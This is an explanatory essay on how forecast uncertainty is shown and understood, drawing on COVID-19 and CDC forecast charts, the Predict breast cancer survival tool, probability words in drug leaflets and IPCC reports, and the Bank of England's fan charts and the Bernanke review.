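In a third experiment, 800 people saw the same chart with its interval labelled as 25%, 50%, 95% or 99%. Average trust was 51, 53, 70 and 67, respectively. Padilla and colleagues worry that people put so much trust in a 25% interval. But a 25% interval is correctly labelled if it contains the outcome a quarter of the time, so it isn't obvious that trust should depend on the percentage.

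Showing uncertainty can reduce trust. *The Impact of Uncertainty Visualization on Trust in Thematic Maps* (Srivastava, Lei and colleagues, 2026) found that readers trusted maps with blurred symbols for uncertain data less than maps without them, and that trust fell as uncertainty increased. Readers may see a band around a line as a sign of expertise but a blurred symbol as a sign of bad data.

*Striking a Balance* (2024) reports a better test of accuracy, because it used Hub death forecasts from five dates and told participants only that the forecasts concerned "a type of disease". As a compromise between showing one summary and showing forty overlapping lines, the researchers sorted the forecasts into eight groups by where they ended up after four weeks, and drew one line from each group. Participants clicked on the chart to mark how many deaths they expected.

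In the first experiment (695 people), those who saw the eight lines missed the actual number by 16% less than those who saw every line. In the second (389 people), they missed it by 11% less. In both experiments, they were also about 9 points less surprised by the outcome on a 100-point scale. People who saw a 95% interval did no better than those who saw every line, and the ranges they marked contained the outcome less often. Trust hardly differed between most of the charts.

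The gain in accuracy is modest, and in the second experiment it was barely statistically significant. The choice of dates may also have contributed to the gain, because the designers classed the forecasts as contrasting with the outcome on three of the five dates and as aligned with it on only one. A chart that gives a lone outlier one of its eight lines makes unusual outcomes look more likely, which helps when the typical forecast is wrong. The advantage might disappear in a week when the models did well.

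Readers also take meaning from incidental features of a chart. Padilla, Fygenson and colleagues found in *Examining Interpretation Strategies for Multiple Forecast Visualizations with Two and Four Forecasts* that people relied on the points where lines crossed. Forecasters advising the Australian government had a similar problem with intervals, because the edges of a band can look like predicted paths. According to *Ensemble forecasts of COVID-19 activity to support Australia’s pandemic response*, drawing a few randomly chosen simulated paths over the band helped, though the team had no capacity to test this formally.

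### What the CDC publishes in 2026

The CDC now publishes ensemble forecasts for influenza, COVID-19 and respiratory syncytial virus (RSV). Its influenza programme, FluSight, dates from 2013, well before the COVID-19 Hub, and the agency added RSV in April 2026. The figures below come from the CDC's *Forecasts of Flu Hospital Admissions* (2026), *COVID-19 Ensemble Forecasts* (2026) and *RSV Ensemble Forecasts* (2026).

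| Virus | Week ending | Forecast of US hospital admissions | Forecasts combined |
|---|---|---|---|
| Influenza | 19 December | 14,200 to 53,300 | 53 |
| COVID-19 | 24 October | 2,500 to 5,800, central estimate 3,600 | 13 |
| RSV | 21 November | 1,200 to 3,000, central estimate 2,000 | 14 |

The COVID-19 and RSV summaries label their ranges as 95% prediction intervals. The influenza summary calls numbers in its range only "likely", which could mean 60% or 95%, and the top of that range is almost four times the bottom. All three pages warn that ensembles "may not reliably predict rapid changes in disease trends", as the case forecasts had shown by 2021.

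Some ensembles combine few forecasts, and October's figure for COVID-19 emergency department visits used only four. The CDC warns that a single model can outperform an ensemble of only a few, and it shows an RSV ensemble whenever there are at least two forecasts. The median of two forecasts is their average, so it doesn't limit the effect of an extreme one.

The agency also issues an outlook for the whole winter, which draws on expert judgement, past seasons and scenario models. In August 2025 it expected the combined peak in hospital admissions for the three viruses to be within 20% of the previous winter's. CDC's *2025-2026 Respiratory Disease Season Outlook Evaluation* found that the total was within that range but that the individual viruses had not behaved as expected.

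Teams began forecasting emergency department visits for COVID-19 in June 2025, according to CDC's *Behind the Model*, and the public report has included these forecasts since February 2026. Visits tend to change direction a week or two before hospital admissions do, so they can give admissions forecasters an early signal, as cases did for deaths. Forecasts of the visits themselves have no such signal, and may go wrong at turning points as the case forecasts did.

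## The Predict breast cancer tool and words for medical risk

Predict, a free website built at the University of Cambridge, is the best-known source of individual forecasts for breast cancer patients. It estimates a woman's chance of being alive 5, 10 or 15 years after surgery for early breast cancer, with and without each further treatment. Doctors offer chemotherapy and other treatments after surgery because cancer cells may remain in the body, but the side effects can be severe, and many of the women treated would have survived anyway.

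The University of Cambridge's *Predicting better* (2021) traces Predict to a conversation at the city's breast unit in 2007. Doctors there disliked the tool they were using because its data came from the United States, so the epidemiologist Paul Pharoah and a PhD student built a British one at weekends. By early 2020 people were opening it 30,000 times a month, and it was the only tool for planning breast cancer treatment recommended by NICE, which writes treatment guidelines for the health service in England.

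### From a tumour to a survival rate

A doctor or patient enters the woman's age, whether she smokes, the tumour's size and grade (from 1 to 3, by how abnormal the cells look), the number of lymph nodes the cancer has reached, and whether screening or symptoms led to its discovery. The form also has fields for laboratory results. The most important are whether the tumour has receptors for the hormone oestrogen (ER-positive) and whether it has too much of a protein called HER2, because some drugs work only on such tumours. The latest version, 3.1, covers five treatments: radiotherapy, hormone therapy, chemotherapy, the HER2 drug trastuzumab, and bisphosphonates, which are bone drugs (Verheul, Doornkamp and colleagues, 2026, *External validation of PREDICT Breast v3.1 for overall survival in international cohorts*).

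Predict combines a model of deaths from breast cancer with a model of deaths from other causes. In the breast cancer model, each characteristic multiplies the hazard, the rate at which women die of the disease at a given time. *An updated PREDICT breast cancer prognostic model including the benefits and harms* (Grootes, Wishart and Pharoah, 2024) lists the multipliers. For ER-positive cancer, each step up in grade multiplies the hazard by e^0.705, or 2.02. One affected lymph node multiplies it by 1.59 compared with none, and discovery by screening multiplies it by 0.73. A woman with a grade 3 tumour and one affected node therefore has about 3.2 times the hazard of an otherwise identical woman with a grade 2 tumour and no affected nodes.

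A treatment lowers this risk by a proportion, so it saves more lives among women at higher risk. Grootes and colleagues treat a 15% chance of dying of breast cancer within ten years as roughly equal to a chemotherapy benefit of 3 percentage points, which implies that chemotherapy prevents about one such death in five. At that rate it would save 6 in 100 women whose risk is 30%, but only 1 in 100 whose risk is 5%. Doctors at the Cambridge Breast Unit usually recommend chemotherapy when the predicted benefit is over 5 points and advise against it when the benefit is under 3.

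### One patient as 100 women

A natural frequency states a probability as a count of people. Farmer, Pearson and colleagues (2021), in *Redevelopment of the Predict*, give some round figures that can serve as an example. Suppose they describe one patient's prospects over ten years:

| Out of 100 women like her | Surgery only | Surgery and further treatment | If breast cancer killed nobody |
|---|---|---|---|
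| Alive after ten years | 60 | 65 | 70 |
| Deaths from other causes | 30 | 30 | 30 |
| Deaths added by the cancer | 10 | 5 | 0 |

The treatment changes the outcome for 5 of the 100 women. Of the rest, 60 would survive without it and 35 die despite it, but all 100 are exposed to the side effects. An advertiser could truthfully say that the treatment halves deaths from the cancer, or that it cuts all deaths by an eighth (from 40 to 35). The counts make it easier to see that both claims refer to the same 5 women.

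The last column shows the limit of what any cancer treatment could do for her. It also explains why women on patient forums often told one another that they preferred a rival tool, CancerMath, because its predictions were more cheerful. Farmer and colleagues point out that CancerMath leaves out deaths from other causes. For this patient, such a tool would show roughly 90 survivors in 100 where Predict shows 60. The two figures could both be right, because one counts only deaths from breast cancer and the other counts deaths from any cause.

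### Why the site has five displays

Predict's original page showed survival as a stacked bar, with a segment for each treatment. Farmer and colleagues gave 50 members of the public a patient's details to enter and asked for her survival rates. For surgery alone, 92% answered correctly, but only 58% did for surgery with hormone therapy, and 46% when chemotherapy was added too. People who got it wrong gave the increase in survival from the added treatment instead of the total survival rate, as if each segment stood for a separate option. Some may have misread the question rather than the chart.

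The redesigned site shows the same results as a table, text, survival curves, a bar chart or an array of icons, one for each of 100 women. It offers several formats because people use the site in different ways. Specialists at the hospital meetings that decide what to recommend spend about three minutes on each patient, and find Predict most useful when the benefit of a treatment is only 3 to 5 percentage points. They need exact figures, and the table is the default. The curves show a patient how the benefit changes over the years. Many users also liked to check one display against another.

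The icons are abstract shapes because women in a focus group found human figures too upsetting. In a related project, reported in *Preferences for graphical presentation of probabilities*, Kramer, Lopes Cardozo and colleagues (2021) interviewed 19 breast cancer survivors about displays for another tool, which estimates the chance of a new cancer in the other breast. One display used human figures, with four coloured women scattered among 96 grey ones to show that chance decides who is affected. A participant wondered whether the rows stood for the years in which the women would fall ill. No display was a clear favourite, although ten participants preferred a bar chart.

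These projects are better evidence of what people like than of what they understand. Farmer and colleagues watched 7 cancer specialists and 12 patients use the new site, and fixed what confused them. The patients had already made their treatment decisions, so they were not reading the numbers under the same strain as a newly diagnosed woman.

### Where the predictions go wrong

The first version of Predict underestimated five-year deaths among women under 41 by a quarter, with about 460 predicted and 610 observed, according to ecancer's *Predicted deaths of young women with breast cancer underestimated by a quarter*. Version 2.2 overestimated deaths because it relied on data from women diagnosed around 2000, and survival has improved a great deal since then. Among ER-positive patients in the West Midlands, it predicted 2,346 deaths from breast cancer within 15 years, but there were 1,725.

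Version 3.0 of Predict, released in 2024, uses data on 35,474 women from eastern England diagnosed with breast cancer from 2000 to 2017, and lowers the hazard by about 5% for each later year of diagnosis. It also counts the deaths that chemotherapy and radiotherapy cause. Grootes and colleagues tested it on about 133,000 women from other parts of England, and the number of breast cancer deaths it predicted was within 10% of the actual number. The update could change many treatment decisions, because 38% of the West Midlands women whom version 2.2 put at medium or high risk are at low risk under version 3.0, and doctors usually advise low-risk women against chemotherapy.

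That 38% is probably too high. Wolbink, van Bodegom-Vos and colleagues (2026) explain in *PREDICT version 3.1 overestimates survival in older women with breast cancer* that the baseline risk in version 3.0 reflected average outcomes among women who had mostly received further treatment. Using that as the risk without treatment makes surgery alone look safer than it is. Version 3.1 corrects for this, which raises both the predicted deaths and the predicted benefits of treatment. The good match between version 3.0 and the English data did not expose the problem, because a model can predict total deaths correctly and still be wrong about what would have happened to the same women without treatment.

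In the largest published comparison of versions 2.2 and 3.1, Vreven, Verheul and colleagues (2025), in *Comparative validation of PREDICT versions 3.1 and 2.2 for overall survival*, used records of 101,282 Dutch women. Overall, version 3.1 was 1.9 points too optimistic about ten-year survival. They also split the women into 36 groups, and some of the errors were far larger:

| Dutch patients | Number | Predicted alive at 10 years | Actually alive |
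|---|---|---|---|
| All | 101,282 | 78.7% | 76.8% |
| Aged 50–75, ER-positive, HER2-negative, stage I | 33,331 | 86.8% | 84.6% |
| Over 75, ER-positive, HER2-negative, stage II | 4,068 | 46.0% | 33.8% |
| Under 50, ER-positive, HER2-positive, stage III | 424 | 69.1% | 79.0% |
| Aged 50–75, ER-negative, HER2-positive, stage III | 509 | 44.6% | 64.6% |

Predict appears accurate on average partly because it predicts too few deaths among older women and too many among some younger women with advanced HER2-positive cancer. Most patients belong to groups where the error is small. Verheul and colleagues found that predicted deaths closely matched actual deaths in Sweden and were slightly too low in the Netherlands. Among women aged 40 or under, version 3.1 predicted too many deaths, mainly for those at highest risk, whereas the first version predicted too few.

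### What "women like you" leaves out

Predict's website defines its number as the likely proportion of similar women who will survive. *Uncertainty of risk estimates from clinical prediction models* (Riley, Collins and colleagues, 2025) suggests that a doctor might describe it as what to expect "in a group of 100 individuals with the same characteristics as you". That statement can be accurate without telling a patient whether she will survive. The number of survivors can also differ from the forecast. If each of 100 women has a 60% chance of surviving ten years, the number alive at the end will usually be between 50 and 70.

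"Like you" means alike in the characteristics on the form, and the form has no field for heart disease, diabetes or any other illness. Wolbink and colleagues tested version 3.1 on 11,041 Dutch women aged 70 or over. On average it gave them a 60% chance of surviving ten years, the same as the example patient, but only 48% survived. For about half of the women, the records showed what other illnesses they had:

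| Other illnesses | Women | Predicted alive at 10 years | Actually alive |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 1,596 | 64% | 62% |
| One | 1,730 | 61% | 49% |
| Three | 620 | 58% | 34% |
| Five or more | 97 | 54% | 13% |

The prediction is good for an older woman who is otherwise healthy but badly wrong for one with several other illnesses, and the website would show both women nearly the same number. The error also makes treatment look more beneficial than it is, because a woman who is likely to die of heart failure within five years has little to gain from preventing a cancer death in the eighth year. The women in this study fell ill between 2005 and 2009, but Wolbink and colleagues argue that survival at these ages has changed little since. The site's advice to use it in consultation with a doctor is sensible, because a doctor who knows the patient can allow for her other illnesses.

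Some people in Farmer's research doubted predictions that ignored their exercise habits or type of surgery. Others doubted that a percentage could apply to them, and one wrote, in Farmer's paraphrase, that the cancer "will come back or it won't". In *Cocreation with Dutch patients of decision‐relevant information to support shared decision‐making*, several patients did not understand what a "personalised" survival rate meant.

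Pharoah thinks doctors tend to overestimate risk when they rely on their own judgment, because they remember the 20 patients whose cancer returned and forget the 80 who were cured. In a review of 200 patients at the Cambridge unit, using Predict moved 7.5% into the group offered chemotherapy and 11% out of it. The university estimates that Predict has spared about 11,000 British women unnecessary chemotherapy, an estimate apparently made by applying the 11% from this one hospital to the whole country.

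The best evidence that such numbers affect choices comes from Predict's sister site for prostate cancer. In a randomised trial of 145 newly diagnosed men, 57% said the predicted chance of dying of the cancer was lower than they had expected, and 36% said they were now less likely to choose surgery or radiotherapy.

### Showing the range around the estimate

Farmer and colleagues put a range of 57% to 63% around the example patient's 60%. An error in the survival rate affects the figures with and without treatment together, so a range wider than the 5-point benefit does not mean the treatment could be useless, though a reader might think it does. Suppose deaths from other causes stay at 30 in 100 and the treatment halves the deaths that the cancer adds. If the true survival rate without treatment is 57%, the cancer adds 13 deaths and treatment prevents about 6.5 of them. If it is 63%, the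 cancer adds 7 and treatment prevents 3.5. Treatment helps in both cases, but a woman who dreads the side effects might accept it for 6.5 in 100 and refuse it for 3.5.

A range of 57% to 63% would also have missed the 48% survival rate of the older Dutch women. Like a poll's margin of error, a range calculated from a model's own data doesn't account for how a patient may differ from the people in that data.

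The redesigned site hides the ranges unless the user asks for them, because feedback was mixed. In Kramer's interviews, 11 of the 19 women wanted to see the uncertainty, but only four had a good understanding of the display, which showed it by partly colouring some of the female icons. One woman said, "It is not about getting cancer in your legs, as it looks now." In *Exploring Cancer Survivor Needs and Preferences for Communicating Personalized Cancer Statistics*, a survivor looking at a 44% survival rate said that a wide range "may give the patient hope", and that the range mattered less when the rate was good.

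*Navigating the Prescription Drug Information System* reports that showing statistical uncertainty may slightly lower people's trust in a number but not necessarily in its source. The effect may differ between readers. *Communicating uncertainty about facts, numbers and science* describes focus groups on breast screening in which a confidence interval confused less-educated women and lowered their trust, while better-educated women generally wanted to see it.

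There is much less evidence on whether a range changes the treatment that people choose. The Winton Centre for Risk and Evidence Communication, which redesigned the site, says its research suggests that ranges don't make it harder to understand the information or to decide. Riley and colleagues want uncertainty to be calculated for every medical model, but they don't want doctors to show it to every patient. They describe a man who would have a biopsy if his risk of prostate cancer was 5% or more. The usual calculation puts his risk at 5.1%, so he would have the biopsy, but averaging over the model's uncertainty puts it at 4.7%, so he would not. Few patients have a risk that close to their own threshold, or know their threshold that precisely.

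### "Common" and "rare"

Drug leaflets in Europe have traditionally described how often side effects occur using words with official definitions. A "common" side effect affects between 1 and 10 people in 100, and a "rare" one between 1 and 10 in 10,000. *Regulatory Interventions for Package Inserts and Patient Medication Information*, a systematic review, describes an experiment in which 120 patients taking statins, which lower cholesterol, estimated their chance of a side effect from either the word or the equivalent number. Those who read "common" estimated 34.2% on average, and those who read the number estimated 8.1%. For "rare", the averages were 18.0% and 2.1%, which are at least 180 times too high with the word and at least 20 times too high with the number.

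The problem is mainly the definitions. In ordinary speech, something that happens to 2 people in 100 isn't "common", so readers who don't know the official scale take the word in its usual sense.

Words also affect what people say they would do. *Words or numbers?*, a meta-analysis of mostly imagined decisions, found that side effects described in words had more influence than numbers on whether people would take a drug, by about half a point on the rating scales used. In a survey in England, *How does the side‐effect information in patient information leaflets influence peoples’ side‐effect expectations?*, how people interpreted the words had little if any effect on how likely they thought they were to have side effects themselves.

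Britain's medicines regulator recommends printing a frequency next to the word, as in "common (affects less than 1 in 10 people)". This is an improvement, but a band is still vague, since the same band covers a risk of 1 in 100 and a risk of 9 in 100. In an experiment with 134 people, exact frequencies worked better than bands for two of four side effects of tamoxifen, a hormone therapy for breast cancer. *Words or numbers?* also found signs in a single study that putting a word next to a number weakens the number's effect, in which case it would be better to give the number alone.

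### Words for climate risks, and for everything else

The Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change (IPCC), the United Nations body that reviews climate science, also gives words official meanings, and readers make the opposite error. "Very likely" means a probability above 90%, but according to Fordham University, most people in one study took it to mean about 70%. The study, *The interpretation of IPCC probabilistic statements around the world* (Budescu, Por and colleagues, 2014), covered 24 countries and 17 languages, so the problem isn't limited to English.

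In both cases, readers' estimates are too close to 50%. They overestimate the small chances described on side-effect labels, and they underestimate the chance of a near-certain change in the climate when it is described as "very likely". Averaging people's estimates produces some of this effect, because someone who misjudges a 95% chance can guess up to 95 points too low but only 5 points too high.

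Printing the number beside the word helped, and for the most extreme terms it doubled the share of people whose reading agreed with the IPCC's definition. This fits the evidence on leaflets, since the comparison here was with the word alone. Budescu (2016) advised the IPCC to print a range with every term and to let authors narrow it where the evidence allows, as in "Likely (65%–75%)". Without a narrower range, readers can't tell whether "likely" means barely likely or close to certain.

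Most probability words have no official meaning. In 2020 YouGov asked people in Britain to rate 16 of them from 0 to 10. "Likely" averaged 6.65, "almost certain" 7.98 and "very unlikely" 2.38. The average for "almost certain" is misleadingly low, because 49% of people rated it 9 and the rest must have averaged about 7. "Maybe" and "50/50" had nearly the same average, but 84% of people rated "50/50" at exactly 5, compared with only half for "maybe".

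YouGov then gave people a probability and asked for the best word to describe it. For a 90% chance, 45% chose "very likely" and 34% chose "almost certain". For a 50% chance, half chose "likely" and only 17% chose "unlikely", although the two outcomes are equally probable. A doctor who says a treatment is "likely" to work could therefore mean anything from an even chance upwards.

YouGov asked people whether a tennis forecast was wrong if a player it gave a small chance went on to win. When the chance was 1%, 49% said the forecast was wrong. Expressing the chances as a count of games won out of 100 simulated games made little difference, except that more people answered "don't know".

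## The Bank of England's fan charts

The Bank of England sets interest rates to keep inflation near a target, currently 2% a year. Changes in rates take time to affect prices, so the Bank has to forecast inflation, and since February 1996 it has published the forecast as a probability distribution. The distribution is drawn as a fan chart, named for the shaded area that widens further into the future. *Risks and Uncertainty in Monetary Policy* (2026) describes the Bank as the first central bank to publish such distributions.

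The Bank's previous chart, introduced in 1993, had a central line with a blue band around it. The edges lay one average forecast error above and below the line, so inflation should have landed inside just over half the time. According to Britton, Fisher and Whitley (1998), in the Bank article *The Inflation Report projections*, readers concentrated on the central line, made too much of small changes in it, and often mistook the edges of the band for upper and lower limits.

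In the 1996 design, the darkest band surrounds the most likely outcome and holds 10% of the probability. Two slightly lighter bands, one above and one below, together hold another 10%. Eight such pairs bring the total to 90%. The remaining 10% lies outside the fan, so about one result in ten should fall there.

### Who decides the width and the tilt

Bank staff prepare the forecast, and the Monetary Policy Committee (MPC), whose nine members vote on interest rates, approves it. The initial width of the fans is based on the Bank's past forecast errors, and the committee can then adjust it. In February 2003, for example, it temporarily widened the fans because of the threat of war with Iraq.

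The committee changes the tilt of the fan charts more often than their width, according to *Forecasting for monetary policy making and communication at the Bank of England* (Bernanke, 2024). Ben Bernanke, a former chair of the US Federal Reserve, wrote the review at the Bank's invitation.

Britton and colleagues give an example of a tilt from 1997, when several building societies became banks and paid windfalls to their members. The Bank thought people would most likely spend only a little of the money in the first year, but that higher spending was much more likely than lower spending. In such cases staff use a model to estimate how the alternative would change inflation, and the committee decides how much weight to give it. If the alternative would raise inflation by 1 percentage point and the committee gives it a weight of 20%, the average forecast moves 0.2 points above the most likely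 one. The sum of these shifts sets the tilt.

### One centre and two spreads

A normal distribution is symmetrical, so the Bank uses a "two-piece" normal, which joins the left half of one bell curve to the right half of another. Wallis (2014), in *The Two-Piece Normal, Binormal, or Double Gaussian Distribution*, traces it to a book by the German psychologist Gustav Fechner that appeared in 1897, ten years after his death. The distribution has a centre μ, which is the most likely value (the mode), a spread σ1 below it and a spread σ2 above it. Its density is

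f(x) = A exp(−(x − μ)² / 2σ1²) for x below μ,

f(x) = A exp(−(x − μ)² / 2σ2²) for x above μ,

where A = 2 / (√(2π) × (σ1 + σ2)). Both halves have height A at the centre, so they meet without a jump. The area under each half is proportional to its spread, which makes the probability below the centre σ1/(σ1 + σ2) and the probability above it σ2/(σ1 + σ2).

A Bank article from 2005 illustrates a tilted forecast with a mode of 2.10%, a median of 2.42% and a mean of 2.50%. Spreads of 0.45 and 0.95 points reproduce all three figures. The chance that inflation comes in below the central projection is then 0.45/1.40, or 32%, and the chance that it comes in above is 68%. The chance that it exceeds 3% is

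(2 × 0.95 / 1.40) × (1 − Φ((3 − 2.10) / 0.95)) = 1.36 × 0.172 = 23%,

with Φ as in the formula for win probabilities. The factor of 1.36 is there because the upper half of an ordinary bell curve holds 50% of the probability and this one holds 68%. A symmetrical forecast with both spreads at 0.70 would put the chance at only 10%.

The example uses RPIX, an older measure of inflation, for which the target was 2.5% until December 2003. Someone who compared only the centre of this forecast, 2.1%, with that target would have expected inflation to undershoot, although the forecast's mean was exactly 2.5%. Wallis (1999), in *Asymmetric density forecasts of inflation and the Bank of England's fan chart*, objected to centring the forecast on the mode for this reason. The mode is the best single guess only if a forecaster regards all misses as equally bad, however large, an assumption he thought unrealistic.

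He proposed bands that leave equal probability above and below. For the same forecast in the example, the Bank's darkest 10% band would run from 2.0% to 2.2%, and his would run from 2.3% to 2.5%.

### How often the bands held

In 2005 four Bank economists checked the calibration of the fans, meaning whether each band had caught its stated share of results. These are their figures, from the Bank of England's *Assessing the MPC's fan charts*:

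| Forecast | Results available | Inside the central 30% | Inside the central 50% |
|---|---|---|---|
| Inflation, one year ahead | 24 | 46% | 63% |
| Inflation, two years ahead | 22 | 36% | 82% |
| GDP growth, one year ahead | 25 | 32% | 52% |
| GDP growth, two years ahead | 21 | 24% | 71% |

The two-year fans look too wide, but the evidence is weak. If the 22 inflation forecasts were independent and the bands were the right width, 18 or more outcomes would fall inside the 50% band only about once in 460 times. The forecasts overlap, though, because the Bank published them three months apart and each looked two years ahead. They amount to about three separate tests, and all three outcomes would fall inside a 50% band one time in eight.

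Several outside economists also thought the fans were too wide, and one rival fan for 2002 was about half as wide as the Bank's. The Bank's inflation fan was already narrowing, almost halving in width between 1998 and 2005. The Bank started from its forecast errors over the previous ten years, which had shrunk as inflation became steadier. But its economists saw no compelling case for narrower fans, because they couldn't tell whether inflation would stay steady. They also argued that a risk may have been worth including even if it never materialised.

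The financial crisis supported their caution, because narrower fans would have done even worse than the Bank's did. In May 2005 the inflation fan had a standard deviation of 0.5 percentage points nine quarters ahead. Centred on 2%, a fan of that width would have run from about 1.2% to 2.8%, but UK inflation passed 5% in September 2008. The growth fan had a standard deviation of 1 point, so it reached about 1.6 points either side of its centre, and the economy shrank by more than 4% in 2009.

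*Cross-calibration of probabilistic forecasts* (2015) found no evidence of miscalibration in the inflation forecasts for 1993 to 2004. For the later forecasts, up to early 2015, it rejected calibration in part of the upper half of the fan, at the levels that inflation was forecast to exceed between 13% and 26% of the time.

The forecast error of 2021 to 2023 was much larger. Inflation reached 11.1% in October 2022. According to the Economics Observatory's *Why did the Bank of England need a review*, the Bank at first treated the rise as temporary and seriously underestimated the effect of the energy crisis that followed Russia's invasion of Ukraine. To include 11%, a 90% fan centred on 2% would need a standard deviation of about 5.5 points, eleven times the 2005 figure. Its lower edge would be at −7%, and a range that wide would be little help in setting interest rates.

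Bernanke found that other central banks and other UK forecasters had done about as badly, and concluded that unusually large errors were probably inevitable. This is a good defence of the central forecast. It is a weaker defence of the fan, which is supposed to allow for shocks that nobody can foresee. The committee did respond once inflation had risen. In November 2022 Deputy Governor Dave Ramsden described a "historically large skew" towards higher inflation, in remarks quoted in Exante Data's *Who knew about the skew?*

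City AM's *Bank of England commits to 'once in a generation' reform* reported that the charts had become increasingly wide by April 2024. This reflects a weakness of basing the width on past errors, which makes the fans narrowest after a long calm and widest after a shock, whatever comes next.

Aikman, Bidder and colleagues (2025), in *Forecasting Macroeconomic Risks in the UK*, judged the Bank's inflation fans relatively well calibrated and its growth fans less so. Fans that are too wide in calm years and too narrow in a crisis can look about right on average. The paper's own method, quantile regression, estimates each part of the distribution directly from data such as oil prices and financial conditions. It did better than the fans in some respects, especially for extreme outcomes.

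### The Bernanke review

Bernanke published his review in April 2024, after about 60 interviews, and recommended that the Bank drop the fan charts. He thought the committee's adjustments to width and tilt had little or no basis in data, so the published probabilities gave a false sense of precision. The committee also didn't systematically adjust the charts to match one another, although a greater risk of high inflation should change the outlook for growth and unemployment. Making them consistent would take hundreds of simulations, which he considered impractical.

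He also thought that few people used them. Most of the journalists and market participants he interviewed agreed that the charts did little to communicate uncertainty, and the media rarely showed them. The public, the press and the markets still paid most attention to the single most likely forecast, a habit the Bank had hoped to break in 1996. The interviews are decent evidence about news coverage, but they don't show whether people who look at a fan chart understand it.

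Focusing on the central line does more harm when the line isn't what the Bank expects. Each forecast assumes that interest rates will follow the path implied by market prices. In November 2022 this assumption produced a forecast of a long recession. At the press conference, the Governor had to explain that the committee favoured something closer to leaving rates unchanged, which implied a much shallower recession. The fan's probabilities depended on the same assumption.

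Bernanke wanted the Bank to replace the charts with its record of forecast errors, a description of the risks in words, and scenarios. A scenario is a second forecast based on a different assumption, such as higher energy prices. It can show how the Bank might react if things go badly, which a fan chart can't.

Before the review came out, Stephen Millard, an economist who spent more than 26 years at the Bank, defended the probabilistic approach in Reuters' *Bank of England forecasts in the dock as Bernanke verdict looms*, comparing economic forecasts to a 20% chance of rain. If the Bank published two or three scenarios without probabilities, nobody could work out the chance of inflation above 3% or check afterwards whether the Bank had judged the probabilities well.

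The recommendation to retire the chart was a main theme of the responses from Bank watchers that Aikman and Barwell (2026) summarise. Charles Goodhart, an economist at the London School of Economics who had recommended scenarios in 2023, titled his response "The grass is always greener: farewell fan charts, welcome scenarios". It appears in King's College London's *The Bernanke Review into the Bank of England's forecast process*.

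Other central banks publish numerical measures of uncertainty while relying less on a committee's judgement. The European Central Bank publishes ranges based on its past errors and surveys its staff for probabilities, according to *Risks and Uncertainty in Monetary Policy*. The quantile regressions of Aikman and colleagues are another option, and they address Bernanke's complaint that the tilt of the fan charts had no basis in data.

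### What the Bank publishes in 2025 and 2026

The Bank of England (2024) committed to acting on all twelve of Bernanke's recommendations, but it still publishes fan charts. By November 2025 its quarterly report had scenarios alongside a central projection. In April 2026 the Bank replaced the central projection with three scenarios because of the war in Iran (Reuters, 2026), but the projection was back by July.

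November's *Monetary Policy Report* (2026) has a central projection, two scenarios and fan charts for inflation, growth and unemployment. Inflation was 3.5% in September, and the Bank expected it to reach about 5% in the middle of 2027. These are its forecasts for the last quarter of each year:

| Inflation | 2026 | 2027 | 2028 | 2029 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Adverse inflation scenario | 4.0% | 5.5% | 3.0% | 2.2% |
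| Central projection | 3.8% | 4.0% | 2.0% | 1.8% |
| Weaker demand scenario | 3.8% | 3.6% | 1.2% | 1.2% |

The fans now have a central band that holds 30% of the probability and two pairs of lighter bands that hold 30% each. The Bank sets the width of the fans from its forecast errors since 2004, excluding the pandemic, and the committee no longer uses the tilt to express its view of the risks. The Bank has kept the chart but removed the part that Bernanke criticised most. The new fan is close to the record of past errors that he suggested to replace the chart, but excluding the pandemic makes it a forecast for a world without another such shock.

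Information about the balance of risks now comes from the scenarios. At the end of 2027, the adverse scenario is 1.5 points above the central projection and the weaker demand scenario is 0.4 points below it. The Bank doesn't publish a probability for either, so readers have to decide how much weight to give each one. Under the method of the 1990s, a weight of 25% on each would have put the average forecast about 0.3 points above the central one.

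### Ranges, vague words and trust

Official figures about the present are uncertain too. Statisticians revise GDP estimates for years, so the Bank's growth fan allows for future revisions to past data. Public bodies often worry that admitting such uncertainty will reduce trust in them. *The effects of communicating uncertainty on public trust in facts and numbers* (van der Bles, van der Linden and colleagues, 2020) tested this in four online experiments with 4,249 people and a field experiment with 1,531 on the BBC News website.

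In the first experiment, 1,122 people read a short text about UK unemployment, the number of tigers in India or global warming. Some saw only an estimate, such as 1,484,000 unemployed. Others also saw a range, from 1,413,000 to 1,555,000, or a sentence explaining that the figure was uncertain and "could be somewhat higher or lower". These are their average ratings:

| Readers saw | How uncertain the number seemed | Trust in the number | Trust in the report's writers |
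|---|---|---|---|
| Estimate only | 4.14 | 4.52 | 4.55 |
| Estimate and range | 4.78 | 4.31 | 4.58 |
| Estimate and vague sentence | 5.82 | 3.51 | 4.19 |

The range made the number seem less certain but reduced trust little or not at all (the 95% interval for the drop was −0.01 to 0.43 points). The vague sentence lowered trust in the number by a full point, probably in part because readers had to guess how far off it might be. It also lowered trust in the writers, but this didn't happen again in the second experiment. Van der Bles and colleagues concluded from all the experiments, including the one with BBC readers, that giving uncertainty in numbers had only a minor effect on trust.

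The second experiment also tested ranges half and twice as wide. The width had no clear effect on how uncertain the number seemed, perhaps because readers had nothing to compare the range with. Someone seeing a fan chart for the first time may find its width just as hard to judge.

Kerr, van der Bles and colleagues (2023), in *The effects of communicating uncertainty around statistics, on public trust*, found much the same in 12 countries. They told 10,519 people that about 17% of those aged 70 to 80 who caught COVID-19 needed hospital care. Adding a range of 10% to 34% lowered trust in the number slightly and didn't affect trust in its source. A vague statement of uncertainty lowered trust in the number more. A second study of 2,309 people in Britain included projections of future deaths, and a range had little effect there too.

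These results are evidence against replacing the fans with words alone, since a purely verbal description of risks is closer to the vague sentence than to the range. But participants rated the numbers immediately after reading them, before anyone could know whether the ranges would prove accurate. The Bank's readers had seen inflation reach 11%, and these experiments can't show how much people would still trust ranges after a miss of that size.
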